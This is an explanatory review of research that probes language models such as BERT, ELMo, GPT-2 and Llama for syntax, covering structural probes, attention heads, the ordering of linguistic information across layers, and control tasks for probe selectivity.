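Some of this drop follows from the method, since removing everything that a probe can memorise is bound to hurt a network whose score depends on memorisation. BERT's 83% is more informative because it comes from words that were ambiguous or new to the probe, where knowing the word isn't enough. Even with the filter, the two networks scored about the same on some tests. A linear probe predicting whether two words are linked in the parse tree scored 64% with BERT and 63% with the untrained copy on the Penn Treebank.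 On Winograd sentences, it scored near 50% with both.

### Inflection and grammaticality in newer models

Two recent studies extended probing from the models of 2018 to larger ones, most of them trained to predict the next word. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, in six languages. One probe predicted a word's inflection, such as past tense or plural, and another predicted its dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked".

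In English, Li and Subramani's linear probes identified inflection with roughly 90% to 100% accuracy at almost every layer. Accuracy for the dictionary form started at 80% to 100% and fell in deeper layers. They ran a control task in which each word form was given a random label. For inflection, accuracy was 40 to 60 percentage points higher on the real labels than on the random ones. For dictionary forms the difference was close to zero, so those probes had mostly memorised words.

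The inflection result may still depend heavily on spelling. When a model split a word into pieces, Li and Subramani used the vector of the last piece. If that piece is "-ed", it usually marks the past tense, and random labels for whole words wouldn't expose this shortcut. The shortcut would also help explain why inflection was already easy to decode at the earliest saved stages of training in the two models they tracked.

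Spelling helps much less in judging whether a whole sentence is grammatical. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) copied 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged the copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained a linear probe on the vector at the end of each sentence to tell the originals from the damaged copies. Then they tested the probe on sentences that linguists had written to illustrate particular rules, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself".

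The obvious alternative to the probe is the probability the model itself gives the sentence. Wang and colleagues measured how often each method scored a random grammatical sentence above a random ungrammatical one, where guessing gives 50%. On the largest test set, using Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights, the probe did so 79% of the time and probability 58%. When the two sentences differed only in the point being tested, probability improved to 75%, still below the probe's 88%. On such pairs, probability beat the probe for a few rules, including the one about "themselves".

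A probe like this could just be detecting odd sentences. Wang and colleagues tested this with pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", which are both grammatical, though one is less plausible. The probe did worse than probability on these pairs, which suggests that it responds more to grammar than to likely meanings. Its scores were only weakly to moderately correlated with probability.

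The same English-trained probe worked to some extent in other languages. On Gemma 2, it ranked Swedish sentences correctly 83% of the time and Chinese ones 67%, while ranking by probability was correct 66% and 58% of the time. Memorised English word combinations would be of little use in Chinese, so at least part of what the probe detects seems to be shared between languages.

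## Parse trees in the geometry of ELMo and BERT

Edge probing tests one relation at a time, so a good score doesn't show that the vectors contain the whole parse tree. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) tested for whole trees by training a probe to find out whether the distances between a sentence's word vectors match the distances between the words in its dependency tree.

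### From distances to a tree

The distance between two words in a tree is the number of links on the path between them. In "dogs chase cats", both nouns depend on "chase", so each noun is 1 link from "chase" and 2 links from the other noun. These distances are enough to rebuild the tree, except for the direction of its links, because two words are linked if the distance between them is 1.

A model's vectors hold much besides grammar, so there is no reason to expect the raw distances between them to match a tree. The probe therefore starts with a linear map B, a table of weights that turns each vector h into a new vector Bh. The squared distance between words i and j is then

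d_B(h_i, h_j)² = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ (B(h_i − h_j)).

In other words, the probe subtracts one new vector from the other, squares each number in the result and adds up the squares. B is the same for every sentence, and it is all that the probe learns. Training looks for the B that minimises

Σ_s (1/|s|²) Σ_{i,j} | d_T(w_i, w_j) − d_B(h_i, h_j)² |,

where d_T is the distance in the hand-checked tree and |s| is the number of words in sentence s. A long sentence has many more pairs of words than a short one, and dividing by |s|² stops it from dominating.

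The reason for squaring is easiest to see with three points. Suppose B puts "dogs" at (0,0), "chase" at (1,0) and "cats" at (1,1). The squared distances are:

- "dogs" to "chase": 1² + 0² = 1
- "chase" to "cats": 0² + 1² = 1
- "dogs" to "cats": 1² + 1² = 2

These squared distances match the tree exactly. The ordinary distance between "dogs" and "cats" is only √2, or about 1.41. For the ordinary distances to be 1, 1 and 2, the three points would have to lie on a straight line with "chase" in the middle. That is possible here but not for "dogs often chase cats", where three words depend on "chase". The verb would have to be halfway between "dogs" and "often" and also halfway between "dogs" and "cats", which would put "often" and "cats" at the same point.

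When squared distances between word vectors represent distances in a parse tree, each link in the tree can have its own direction at right angles to all the others. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared lengths of the links along any path then add up to the squared distance between its ends. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019) calls such layouts Pythagorean embeddings. Hewitt and Manning had used squared distances because they worked better in practice, and left the reason as an open question.

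To get a parse from the predicted distances, the researcher computes a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to find it is to go through the pairs from closest to furthest and link each pair unless a path already connects them. In the example, this links "chase" to both nouns and skips the pair "dogs" and "cats". The predictions don't have to be exact, since distances of 0.8, 1.3 and 1.7 would give the same tree.

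A second probe, with its own map B, gives the direction of the links by predicting each word's depth. Depth is the number of links between a word and the root, so "chase" has depth 0 and the nouns have depth 1. Hewitt and Manning trained this probe so that the squared length ‖Bh_i‖² matches the depth of word i. When two words are linked, the deeper one depends on the other.

### How much of the tree the probe recovered

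Hewitt and Manning trained and tested the probes on the Penn Treebank. The table gives the share of links recovered, the average rank correlation between predicted and true distances, and how often the depth probe identified the root.

| Source of the distances or depths | Links recovered (%) | Distance correlation | Root found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain linking each word to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
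| ELMo's context-free word vectors | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| The same vectors, blended with their neighbours | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
| Untrained network over ELMo's word vectors | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, first contextual layer | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT, 12 layers (layer 7) | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
| BERT, 24 layers (layer 15) | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |

Almost half the links in English join neighbouring words, so a simple chain does well. The untrained network beat the chain by 11 points, mostly by departing from it in simple ways. ELMo beat the untrained network by another 17 points. This is good evidence that training added something, because the untrained network had layers of the same size and received the same word vectors. The evidence for BERT is a little weaker, since Hewitt and Manning built their untrained network on ELMo's word vectors and did not test a BERT with random weights.

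They also varied the number of dimensions B could use. Accuracy stopped rising at 64 to 128 dimensions for all three models, whose vectors have 768 or 1,024 dimensions, so the trees seem to take up a small part of the space. An exact Pythagorean layout needs one dimension per link, so 64 dimensions are enough for a sentence of 65 words.

In their abstract, Hewitt and Manning describe the result as evidence that "entire syntax trees are embedded implicitly" in the models' geometry. That goes somewhat beyond the scores, since the best probe still got about one link in six wrong. They are more careful in their discussion. Their hypothesis was that a single linear map makes squared distance match tree distance for every pair of words, and they write that the study "is limited to testing that hypothesis", not syntactic knowledge in general. They expected that a deep neural network used as a probe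 would almost certainly parse better.

The probe learns from labelled trees, so some of its success could come from that training rather than from structure in the model's vectors. Hewitt and Manning checked for this by testing the probe on ELMo's context-free vectors, where it failed. This check isn't very demanding, because those vectors don't even record word order. Hewitt later helped to develop control tasks as a stricter check.

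### Grammatical relations in BERT's attention

The structural probe works on the vectors that a layer produces. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) studied attention, a step in computing those vectors. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, and the 12-layer BERT has 144 in total. For each word, a head assigns a weight to every word in the text, with the weights adding up to 1, and then mixes information from those words in proportion to their weights.

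Clark and colleagues treated each head as a parser that needed no training. For a given word, they took the other word that received the most weight as the head's prediction. In "Anna sold the car", a head that specialises in direct objects should put most of the weight for "car" on "sold". They compared the best head for each relation with the best fixed rule, such as always choosing the word two places to the left. The table gives accuracy in percent.

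| Relation | Best attention head | Best fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner ("the" and "car") | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object ("car" and "sold") | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Object of a preposition | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Subject ("Anna" and "sold") | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Noun modifying a noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Picking the best of 144 heads could inflate the score by chance, but chance can't explain a lead of 47 points on direct objects. For words that aren't nouns, that head has nothing to link and puts most of its weight on a marker that separates passages. Clark and colleagues found that changing the weight on this marker has little effect on BERT's output.

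Another attention head linked expressions that refer to the same thing. It identified a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 52% for a method that picks the nearest mention with the same main word and 69% for a system of hand-written rules.

No single head came close to parsing whole sentences. Clark and colleagues note that they highlighted relations on which the heads do unusually well, and that on many others the heads barely improve on a fixed rule. They therefore trained probes to combine the heads. The simplest probe learned one weight for each head in each direction, 288 in all, and in 61% of cases correctly identified the word that a given word depends on. When the weights could also vary with the GloVe vectors of the two words, accuracy rose to 77%.

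The same probe scored 30% with attention from a BERT whose layers had random weights. However, a small network that used GloVe vectors and the distance between the words, without BERT, reached 58%. BERT's attention therefore added about 19 points over this baseline. The 61% is arguably more impressive than the 77%, because a probe with 288 numbers and no access to the words can't memorise which words go together.

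### The fullest statement of the claim

Manning, Clark and colleagues (2020) combined their attention and structural probe studies in *Emergent linguistic structure in artificial neural networks trained by self-supervision*. They argued that models learn major aspects of sentences' hierarchical structure just by trying to predict masked words. Linguists and engineers had usually assumed that a system would need built-in grammar or hand-labelled trees for this. The attention study provided evidence of particular relations and coreference, and the structural probe provided evidence of whole trees.

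Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a plain-language account of the structural probe, gives an example of why prediction might require grammar. A story begins, "The chef who went to the store was out of food." Sensibly, the chef would next stock up and return to the restaurant. A model that parsed "the store was out of food" as a unit might instead predict that the chef would try another store. A model that links "was" to "chef" will predict the text better.

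This makes the claim plausible, and the two studies support a good part of it. Trees and relations are decodable, and training makes them much more so. But neither study compared word prediction with another training task, so they don't show that prediction in particular was responsible. They also didn't change the model's vectors or attention to test whether its predictions depended on the trees. The paper is mainly about masked-word prediction, so it provides little evidence about models like GPT.

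### The score depends on how the probe learns

Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, questioned whether probing needed a new method at all. They kept the same map B, with the same number of weights, and trained it with a standard method for parsers. At each step, the program computes the minimum spanning tree from the current distances and compares its total length with that of the correct tree. The loss is the difference:

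loss = (total length of the correct tree) − (total length of the shortest tree).

It is zero when the correct tree is the shortest one. A map can achieve this without getting any distance right, as long as it places linked words near each other and other words far apart.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested the structural probe and a parser on the last layer of a multilingual BERT. The parser recovered more links in seven of nine languages, leading by 11.1 points in English. The structural probe had the higher correlation between predicted and true distances in all nine. When they recalculated the distances from each method's predicted trees, the average difference in correlation almost disappeared.

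They tentatively recommended counting links because researchers understand that measure better. The correlation seems more relevant to Hewitt and Manning's hypothesis, though, because that hypothesis is about distances between all pairs of words. The comparison shows that a linear map can extract more of the tree from BERT than the structural probe suggested. It also shows that a tree can be recovered even if the vectors are not arranged as Hewitt and Manning proposed, so a high share of correct links is weak evidence for that geometry.

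### Nonsense words with normal grammar

A probe could also recover links by relying on what words mean. In "dogs chase cats", it might link "chase" and "cats" because chasing is something that happens to cats. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) removed this kind of clue by taking English sentences with hand-checked trees and replacing many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words of the same grammatical type, with suitable endings. For example, "dogs chase cats" might become "blems snope drabs", which has the same tree.

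They trained the structural probe and the parser-style probe on normal sentences, using the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained variant of BERT) and GPT-2, and then tested both probes on the nonsense. The share of links that the parser-style probe recovered fell by an average of 15.4 points. The probe still beat every baseline, and with BERT it beat context-free word vectors with added position information by 20.4 points.

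The structural probe did worse. Its main baseline ignored the words and used the most common links for sentences of each length. BERT's lead over this baseline in distance correlation shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below even the 0.584 of a simple chain that links each word to the next.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell concluded that the probes rely partly on meaning and that their scores shouldn't be cited as evidence about syntax. They did not conclude that BERT lacks syntax. Neither the probes nor the models had been trained on the invented words, so the probes could be at fault, or the strange input might disturb the models' vectors for reasons unrelated to grammar. There were too few invented words to retrain the probes. The 20.4 points that remained are therefore a good sign that BERT encodes some structure independently of familiar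 word meanings.

They also point out that these probes test only a small part of syntax. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees if the links have no direction or label, but just over a billion if they have directions and the 36 labels of a standard scheme.

### What holds in larger models

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) applied the structural probe to two larger models trained only to predict the next word, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, which have about 7 billion weights each. It also tested the 24-layer BERT, and it added an extended version of the probe, the polar probe, which also predicts the direction and type of each link. Overall, both probes recovered links far better than a rule based on word distance or the raw distances between vectors, so the basic result isn't limited to masked-word prediction.

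The probes' accuracy fell as linked words got further apart and as they sat deeper in the tree. At a depth of 10, the probes did about as well as the raw vectors. In simple generated sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", putting three words between the subject and verb cut accuracy by about 40 percentage points.

Nearby nouns also caused errors. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the polar probe often linked "moves" to "cat" as well as to "mouse", and most of its parses were wrong. Errors were more common when the two nouns were both singular or both plural. The problem was somewhat milder in BERT. These results come from a controlled set of 80,000 sentences, so they are stronger evidence than the few examples Stanford NLP had shown in which BERT placed a subject and verb close together despite several nouns between them.

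How predictable the words were made little difference, which seems to conflict with the results on nonsense sentences. The results may differ because an unlikely word is still familiar, while an invented word is new to both the model and the probe. As for the effect of distance, Diego-Simón and colleagues note that the training data are heavily skewed towards links between adjacent words, which may bias the probe towards short links. The models might also store syntax in a non-linear form, or represent some of it wrongly. The study can't separate these explanations.

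An average over all links also hides large differences between grammatical relations. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, scored 42 relations separately in five models, from the 12-layer BERT to GPT-J, a next-word model with 6 billion weights. The structural probe did best on links with a fairly fixed form, such as the one between "was" and "sold" in "was sold". Its worst results included links between a main clause and an adverbial clause, such as the one between "sold" and "needed" in "Anna sold the car because she needed money". The probe did better on objects than on subjects, as BERT's attention heads had.

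Three measurements explained about 74% of this variation in BERT: the average distance between the linked words, how much that distance varied, and how diverse the governing words were, with similar words counted as less diverse than dissimilar ones. A relation's frequency did not account for the differences. The probe did worse on relations with more diverse governing words, and the pattern was similar in the other four models.

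Vigneaux and colleagues see this as a limit on abstraction, since a fully abstract representation of "object of a verb" should work equally well for any verb. That reading is reasonable, but they measured how well the probe performed. The probe has to fit every word in a relation with a single linear map, and it may fit a varied set less well even if the model handles all of the words correctly.

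If a model's command of grammar depended on the trees that probes find, we might expect models with better probe scores to do better on grammar tests. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) looked for this link in 32 models with up to 8 billion weights. One of the colleagues was Manning, who had helped invent the structural probe. The grammar test, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, and a model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

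Structural-probe scores explained only about 5% of the differences between models, and the relationship was not statistically significant. Two other syntax probes did no better. The scores predicted success on one type of pair, which tests whether a model matches words like "himself" to the right noun. But a control probe unrelated to syntax predicted success on a different type, so an isolated result like this could easily be a coincidence.

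Agarwal and colleagues also compared the probe and the model sentence by sentence. For four difficult sets of pairs, they checked whether the probe recovered the link that seemed to matter, such as the one between a subject and its verb. In three of the sets, for most models, one succeeded where the other failed in 40% to 60% of cases, which is roughly what one would expect if the two were unrelated.

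This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a probe score as a measure of how well a model handles grammar. It is weaker evidence that models don't use trees, because most of the models did well on the test overall, which left little variation to explain, and a linear probe can miss structure that a model stores in another form. Neither Agarwal and colleagues nor Vigneaux and colleagues altered the vectors to see whether the models' choices changed, and Vigneaux and colleagues write that nobody has yet proved that models use the encoding these probes detect.

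## The order in which BERT's layers reveal linguistic information

The structural probe did best on layers near the middle of BERT. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) asked whether other linguistic properties are also found in particular layers. Older language software often worked as a pipeline of separate programs. A tagger labelled each word's part of speech, a parser used the tags to build a tree, and later programs used the tree to work out who did what to whom. Tenney and colleagues concluded that these kinds of information appear across BERT's layers in roughly the same order.

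Later tests partly support that order as an average, but they give much less support to the idea that each layer carries out one step of a pipeline.

### Two measures of where a task sits

Tenney and colleagues ran edge probing on eight tasks. Layer 0 is BERT's context-free word vectors, and the layers above it add context.

For the first measure, the probe can draw on every layer at once. It receives a weighted mixture of a word's vectors,

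h = γ (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + … + s_L h_L),

where h_ℓ is the vector at layer ℓ and L is the top layer. Training sets an overall scale γ and the weights s_ℓ, which are positive and add up to 1. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under these weights:

E_s = Σ_{ℓ=0}^{L} ℓ · s_ℓ.

For the second measure, the researcher trains a series of probes. The first may use only layer 0, the next may use layers 0 and 1, and so on to the top. The gain from layer ℓ is

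Δ_ℓ = Score_ℓ − Score_{ℓ−1},

and the expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

E_Δ = Σ_{ℓ=1}^{L} ℓ · Δ_ℓ / Σ_{ℓ=1}^{L} Δ_ℓ.

Here is an invented example with three layers above layer 0.

| Layers the probe may use | Task A: score | Task A: gain | Task B: score | Task B: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | – | 70 | – |
| 0 and 1 | 82 | 12 | 74 | 4 |
| 0 to 2 | 88 | 6 | 80 | 6 |
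| 0 to 3 | 90 | 2 | 90 | 10 |

The expected layer is (1 × 12 + 2 × 6 + 3 × 2) / 20 = 1.5 for task A and (1 × 4 + 2 × 6 + 3 × 10) / 20 = 2.3 for task B. Both tasks start at 70 and end at 90, so their expected layers differ only because the gains occur at different layers. The average excludes the probe's performance at layer 0.

### The order they found

In the 24-layer BERT, parts of speech came first, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference.

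Parts of speech come first in this order on the basis of a small gain in accuracy. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, a probe on layer 0 already gets 89% of the tags right, compared with about 97% for edge probing on the whole model. The expected layer for this task therefore describes only the last 8 points or so, which come from context.

The two measures also peak in different layers for many tasks, with the largest gains in layers 1 to 7 and the largest mixture weights in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy examples that a probe can classify from shallow cues, with harder examples resolved in much later layers. The expected layer is an average, so it hides this spread. An expected layer of 5 could mean that all of the gain came at layer 5, or that half came at layer 1 and half at layer 9.

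Information about grammar was concentrated in fewer layers than information about meaning. For proto-roles and relations, the weights were close to even across the network. Perfectly even weights over layers 0 to 24 give a centre of gravity of 12 for any task, so for these two tasks the measure is almost no help in locating the information.

### "He smoked Toronto in the playoffs"

Tenney and colleagues also followed single sentences through the layers. One begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", where "toronto" is a sports team that lost badly. Probes on the lowest layers labelled "toronto" as a place. By layer 2 or 3 they labelled it as the thing being smoked, and over layers 3 to 7 the entity label changed from a place to an organisation. The probes therefore identified its semantic role before its correct entity type, although the traditional pipeline labels entities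 first.

The revision did follow the pipeline order in another sentence, which begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview". The probes first labelled "today" as a common noun and a date. The labels changed to part of a proper name in layers 3 to 5, to part of an organisation in layers 4 and 5, and to the one doing the blacking out in layers 6 to 9.

Tenney and colleagues take such cases to show that BERT can revise a low-level decision using higher-level information. That's plausible, but the Toronto sentence doesn't show that the semantic role caused the new label, since "playoffs" and "hits" suggest a team on their own. The labels also come from the probes, and since each probe is trained separately, some changes from layer to layer could come from the probes' training.

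Tenney and colleagues presented their study as exploratory and limited to one model. They warned that a probe can miss a pattern that is there, and that finding a pattern doesn't show how the model uses it.

BERT's layers could reveal parts of speech before syntax trees without working as a pipeline, in which the parser can't start without the tagger's output. Two separate computations that both start from the words would produce the same order if the one for trees took more layers. The order does show that a probe needs more of the network for coreference than for parts of speech. To show that one step feeds the next, a researcher would have to erase the part-of-speech information in an early layer and check whether semantic roles become harder to decode in later layers. Amnesic probing, which removes a property and measures the damage to the model's predictions, ranks BERT's layers differently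 from ordinary probing.

### Dutch and multilingual BERT

De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, repeated the analysis in Dutch, using a Dutch BERT and the multilingual BERT, which was trained on 104 languages. They tested parts of speech, dependencies, entities and coreference, and found roughly the same order in both models. The multilingual model's weights always peaked in an earlier layer than the Dutch model's, so layer numbers from one model don't apply to another.

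They then looked at part-of-speech tagging alone, using 26 probes, one for each layer of each model. All 26 were right on 85% of the test words. On the remaining 1,720 words, the pattern across layers depended on the part of speech. Accuracy on small closed classes, such as determiners and pronouns, improved for about six layers and then levelled off. Accuracy on nouns rose quickly, while accuracy on verbs went on improving for longer. Accuracy on adjectives and adverbs fell in the later layers, where the probes had trouble distinguishing the two.

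Part-of-speech tagging is therefore not really a single step that happens in one place. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the later layers lose information about some general categories because BERT must finally predict a particular word. If so, a drop in a probe's score near the top reflects the training task and is not evidence that the model has finished processing grammar.

### Longer distances need more layers

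Coreference often links words that are far apart, while a part-of-speech tag belongs to one word, so the order might reflect distance more than the type of information. In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) reproduced the original results on the 12-layer BERT and then sorted the examples by context length, the distance from the first to the last word that the probe has to label.

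Longer examples had higher expected layers in coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations. Among examples of similar length, dependencies always had a lower expected layer than entities. But when Slobodkin and colleagues compared long dependencies with short entities, the dependencies had the higher expected layer. A researcher whose data had long dependencies and short entities would therefore conclude that BERT finds entities first.

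Varying the mix of lengths could put the seven tasks in 196 different orders, though 5,040 are possible and some of the mixes were extreme. Still, distance clearly accounts for part of the ranking, and its effect isn't specific to language. In Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM, too, the second layer was better than the first for identifying more distant words.

The same doubt applies to *Derivational Probing* (2025), which combined the expected layer with the structural probe to see which parts of a parse tree appear first. In both sizes of BERT, the links inside phrases such as "a major stir" appeared in earlier layers than the links between the main verb and its direct dependents. BERT may be building the tree from the bottom up, but the order could also arise because links inside a phrase tend to be short.

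In GPT-2, both kinds of link emerged at about the same depth. GPT-2 reads only from left to right, which complicates the comparison with BERT, but the result is still a reason not to assume that BERT's order holds for models that predict the next word.

*Derivational Probing* also linked timing to mistakes in matching verbs with their subjects. The smaller BERT tended to fail when the main structure formed too early, and the larger one when it formed too late. The researchers suggest that the best time is in between. But one model failed on only 16 of 1,000 sentence pairs and the other on 17, so the opposite results could easily be noise.

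### Late, or just spread out?

Using the published numbers, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, found that the pipeline order had a correlation of 0.933 with the expected layer and 0.319 with the centre of gravity across the eight tasks. With only eight tasks, the second correlation is indistinguishable from chance, so the evidence for the pipeline order comes almost entirely from the expected layer.

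Niu and colleagues then showed that the expected layer may reflect something other than depth. All eight tasks had their largest gain in one of the first four layers, six of them in the first. Gains continued for longer on the tasks late in the pipeline. A task that gained equally from each of 24 layers would have an expected layer of 12.5, even though the layers near the middle contributed no more than the others. The evenness of the gains followed the pipeline order almost as closely as the expected layer did, with an absolute correlation of 0.869. They argue that the data fit equally well with grammar and meaning developing side by side throughout the network, with meaning more spread out.

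This explanation fits the numbers better than a chain of steps does, but it doesn't rule the chain out. The early gains on coreference may come from easy cases, such as two mentions of the same name, and the hard cases might still depend on earlier parsing. Niu and colleagues also object that layer numbers show only an order, so they shouldn't be averaged. That objection seems less serious, because each layer is one more round of computation, and an average number of rounds is meaningful.

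Their own probe learned a separate set of layer weights for each sentence. They ran it from 20 random starting points on ten tests from another study, by Ganesh Jawahar and colleagues. That study had reported surface features in BERT's lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. The new probe also found surface features, such as sentence length, in lower layers. But the syntactic and semantic tests were practically inseparable by layer, with a rank correlation of 0.134 with the supposed order. This may be partly because the "semantic" tests included verb tense and whether the subject is singular, which many linguists would call grammar.

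The layer with the most weight also changed from sentence to sentence. In a model with only 12 layers, its position had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 2.4 layers, depending on the test. The words that the probe relied on varied much less. To identify tense, for example, it nearly always relied on the verb, whichever layer had the most weight.

### Layers in current models

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of 337 articles, notes that earlier reviews located much of the syntactic information in the middle layers. But BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results in the new review, so this finding is largely about one family of models.

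Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, studied DeepSeek-V3, a newer model with 671 billion weights. They paired about 2,000 sentences with partners that had the same sequence of parts of speech but a different meaning, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also paired sentences with paraphrases. Then they measured whether sentences that were close neighbours in one set had partners that were close neighbours in the other. A score of 0 means no relation, and 1 means the nearest neighbours always match. Because this method trains no probe, its results can't come from a probe learning the task itself.

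For shared grammar, the score was above 0.7 at every layer when the vectors preserved word order. For paraphrases, it was low in the early layers and high in the middle ones, and clearly dropped only at the last layer. So meaning becomes prominent later than grammar, as in the pipeline, but grammar doesn't have a stage of its own. Two smaller models, with 7 and 12 billion parameters, gave similar results. The high early score for grammar may not reflect any parsing, because a sequence of parts of speech is easy to guess from the individual words.

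Acevedo and colleagues also estimated the part of each vector that carries a sentence's meaning by averaging the vectors of its translations into six languages. Subtracting this part hardly affected the similarity in grammar, but subtracting the shared grammatical part had a stronger effect on the similarity in meaning. We would expect this if meaning builds on grammar. However, they subtracted these parts from stored vectors, so the result shows how the vectors are arranged, not what DeepSeek-V3 would have computed without its grammatical information.

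Li and Subramani found a flat profile at the level of single words too, with inflection scores that changed little across layers. The dictionary form became harder to recover in deeper layers, most steeply in Turkish, where a linear probe's accuracy fell from 95% to 25%. Accuracy fell less for a probe with a hidden layer, so where a property appears to be located can depend on the probe as well as on the model.

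The ranking of layers can also depend on where inside each layer the probe reads. A transformer layer performs several operations, and probing studies usually use only its final output. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, probed eight points within each layer of nine Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 models, using 24 text classification tasks in 31 languages. The best results came from layers 50% to 70% of the way up. At 60% depth, the layer's final output beat the top layer's by only about half a point on average, and in one model it did worse. At the same depth, the rescaled vector that enters the layer's feedforward network beat the top layer by 2.4 points. These tasks don't separate grammar from meaning, so they can't test the pipeline order.

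## Does the probe find structure or learn it?

A high probing score can reflect structure that the language model built into its vectors or what the probe learned from its labels. The high scores of untrained LSTMs suggest that the probe's own learning can have a large effect. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this effect by giving the probe a task that it can only memorise.

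### Building a control task

For part-of-speech tagging, the procedure has four steps:

1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each word, with common tags more likely. "Sold" might get "determiner" and "car" might get "adverb".
3. Give every occurrence of a word the tag drawn for it, whatever the context.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same vectors with these tags, and score it on new sentences.

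The random tags have nothing to do with grammar. To get them right, the probe has to work out which word a vector belongs to and remember that word's tag, and on words missing from its training sentences it can only guess. Selectivity is then

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang built a second control task for predicting dependency edges, which link each word to the word it depends on. The control task randomly assigns each word one of three rules: always choose the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last. The bilinear probe scores each pair of words by multiplying their vectors through a matrix of weights, so it is the closest equivalent to a linear probe for pairs. The table gives results in percent for ELMo's first contextual layer.

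| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Tagging, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency edges, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

In part-of-speech tagging, adding a hidden layer to the probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. The hidden layer therefore mostly helped the probe memorise, and even the linear probe memorised a lot.

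The −0.7 looks worse than it is because the two tasks aren't equally hard. In the control task for edges, the probe has only three rules to remember, while a real edge can lead to any word in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang accept that one might prefer the more accurate non-linear probes here, because a bilinear probe seems unable to extract some information about trees.

Cutting the probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 kept nearly all of its tagging accuracy (97.2%) and lowered its control score to 80.6%, for a selectivity of 16.6. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it did little to improve selectivity in tagging.

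### ELMo's second layer comes out ahead

Earlier studies had found that ELMo's first contextual layer is slightly better than its second for parts of speech, but the second layer has higher selectivity. These are the linear probe's results, with the control scores in the last two rows calculated from the other columns.

| Vectors | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first contextual layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
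| ELMo, second contextual layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network over ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy comes from word identity, which is easier to read from that layer. They also point out that the second layer barely beats the untrained network on accuracy but gives the probe much less opportunity to rely on word identity. This is a good argument that training added something to the second layer.

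The second layer's higher selectivity is weaker evidence that it represents parts of speech better than the first. Its accuracy on real tags is 0.6 points lower, and it leads in selectivity only because its accuracy on random tags is 6 points lower. A layer can become more selective just by holding less information about which word it represents. The second layer also has no lead with the bilinear probe for dependency edges, where its selectivity was 6.2 and the first layer's was 6.7.

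*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested directly whether the control score measures only the probe. It compared two ordinary probes of GPT-2 with prompting, which trains a series of vectors to place before the text so that GPT-2 itself produces the label. With the trained GPT-2, prompting scored 94.3% on real tags and 74.5% on random ones, a selectivity of 19.8 points. This was the lowest of the three methods, which suggests that prompting memorises the most.

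The results for a GPT-2 with random weights suggested the opposite. Prompting got only 13.1% of the real tags right, hardly more than the 12.6% from always choosing the most common tag, while a probe with a hidden layer got 47.9%. Random weights also lowered the score on random tags for all three methods, from 69.6% to 45.7% for the hidden-layer probe. If that score depended on the probe alone, it should have stayed the same.

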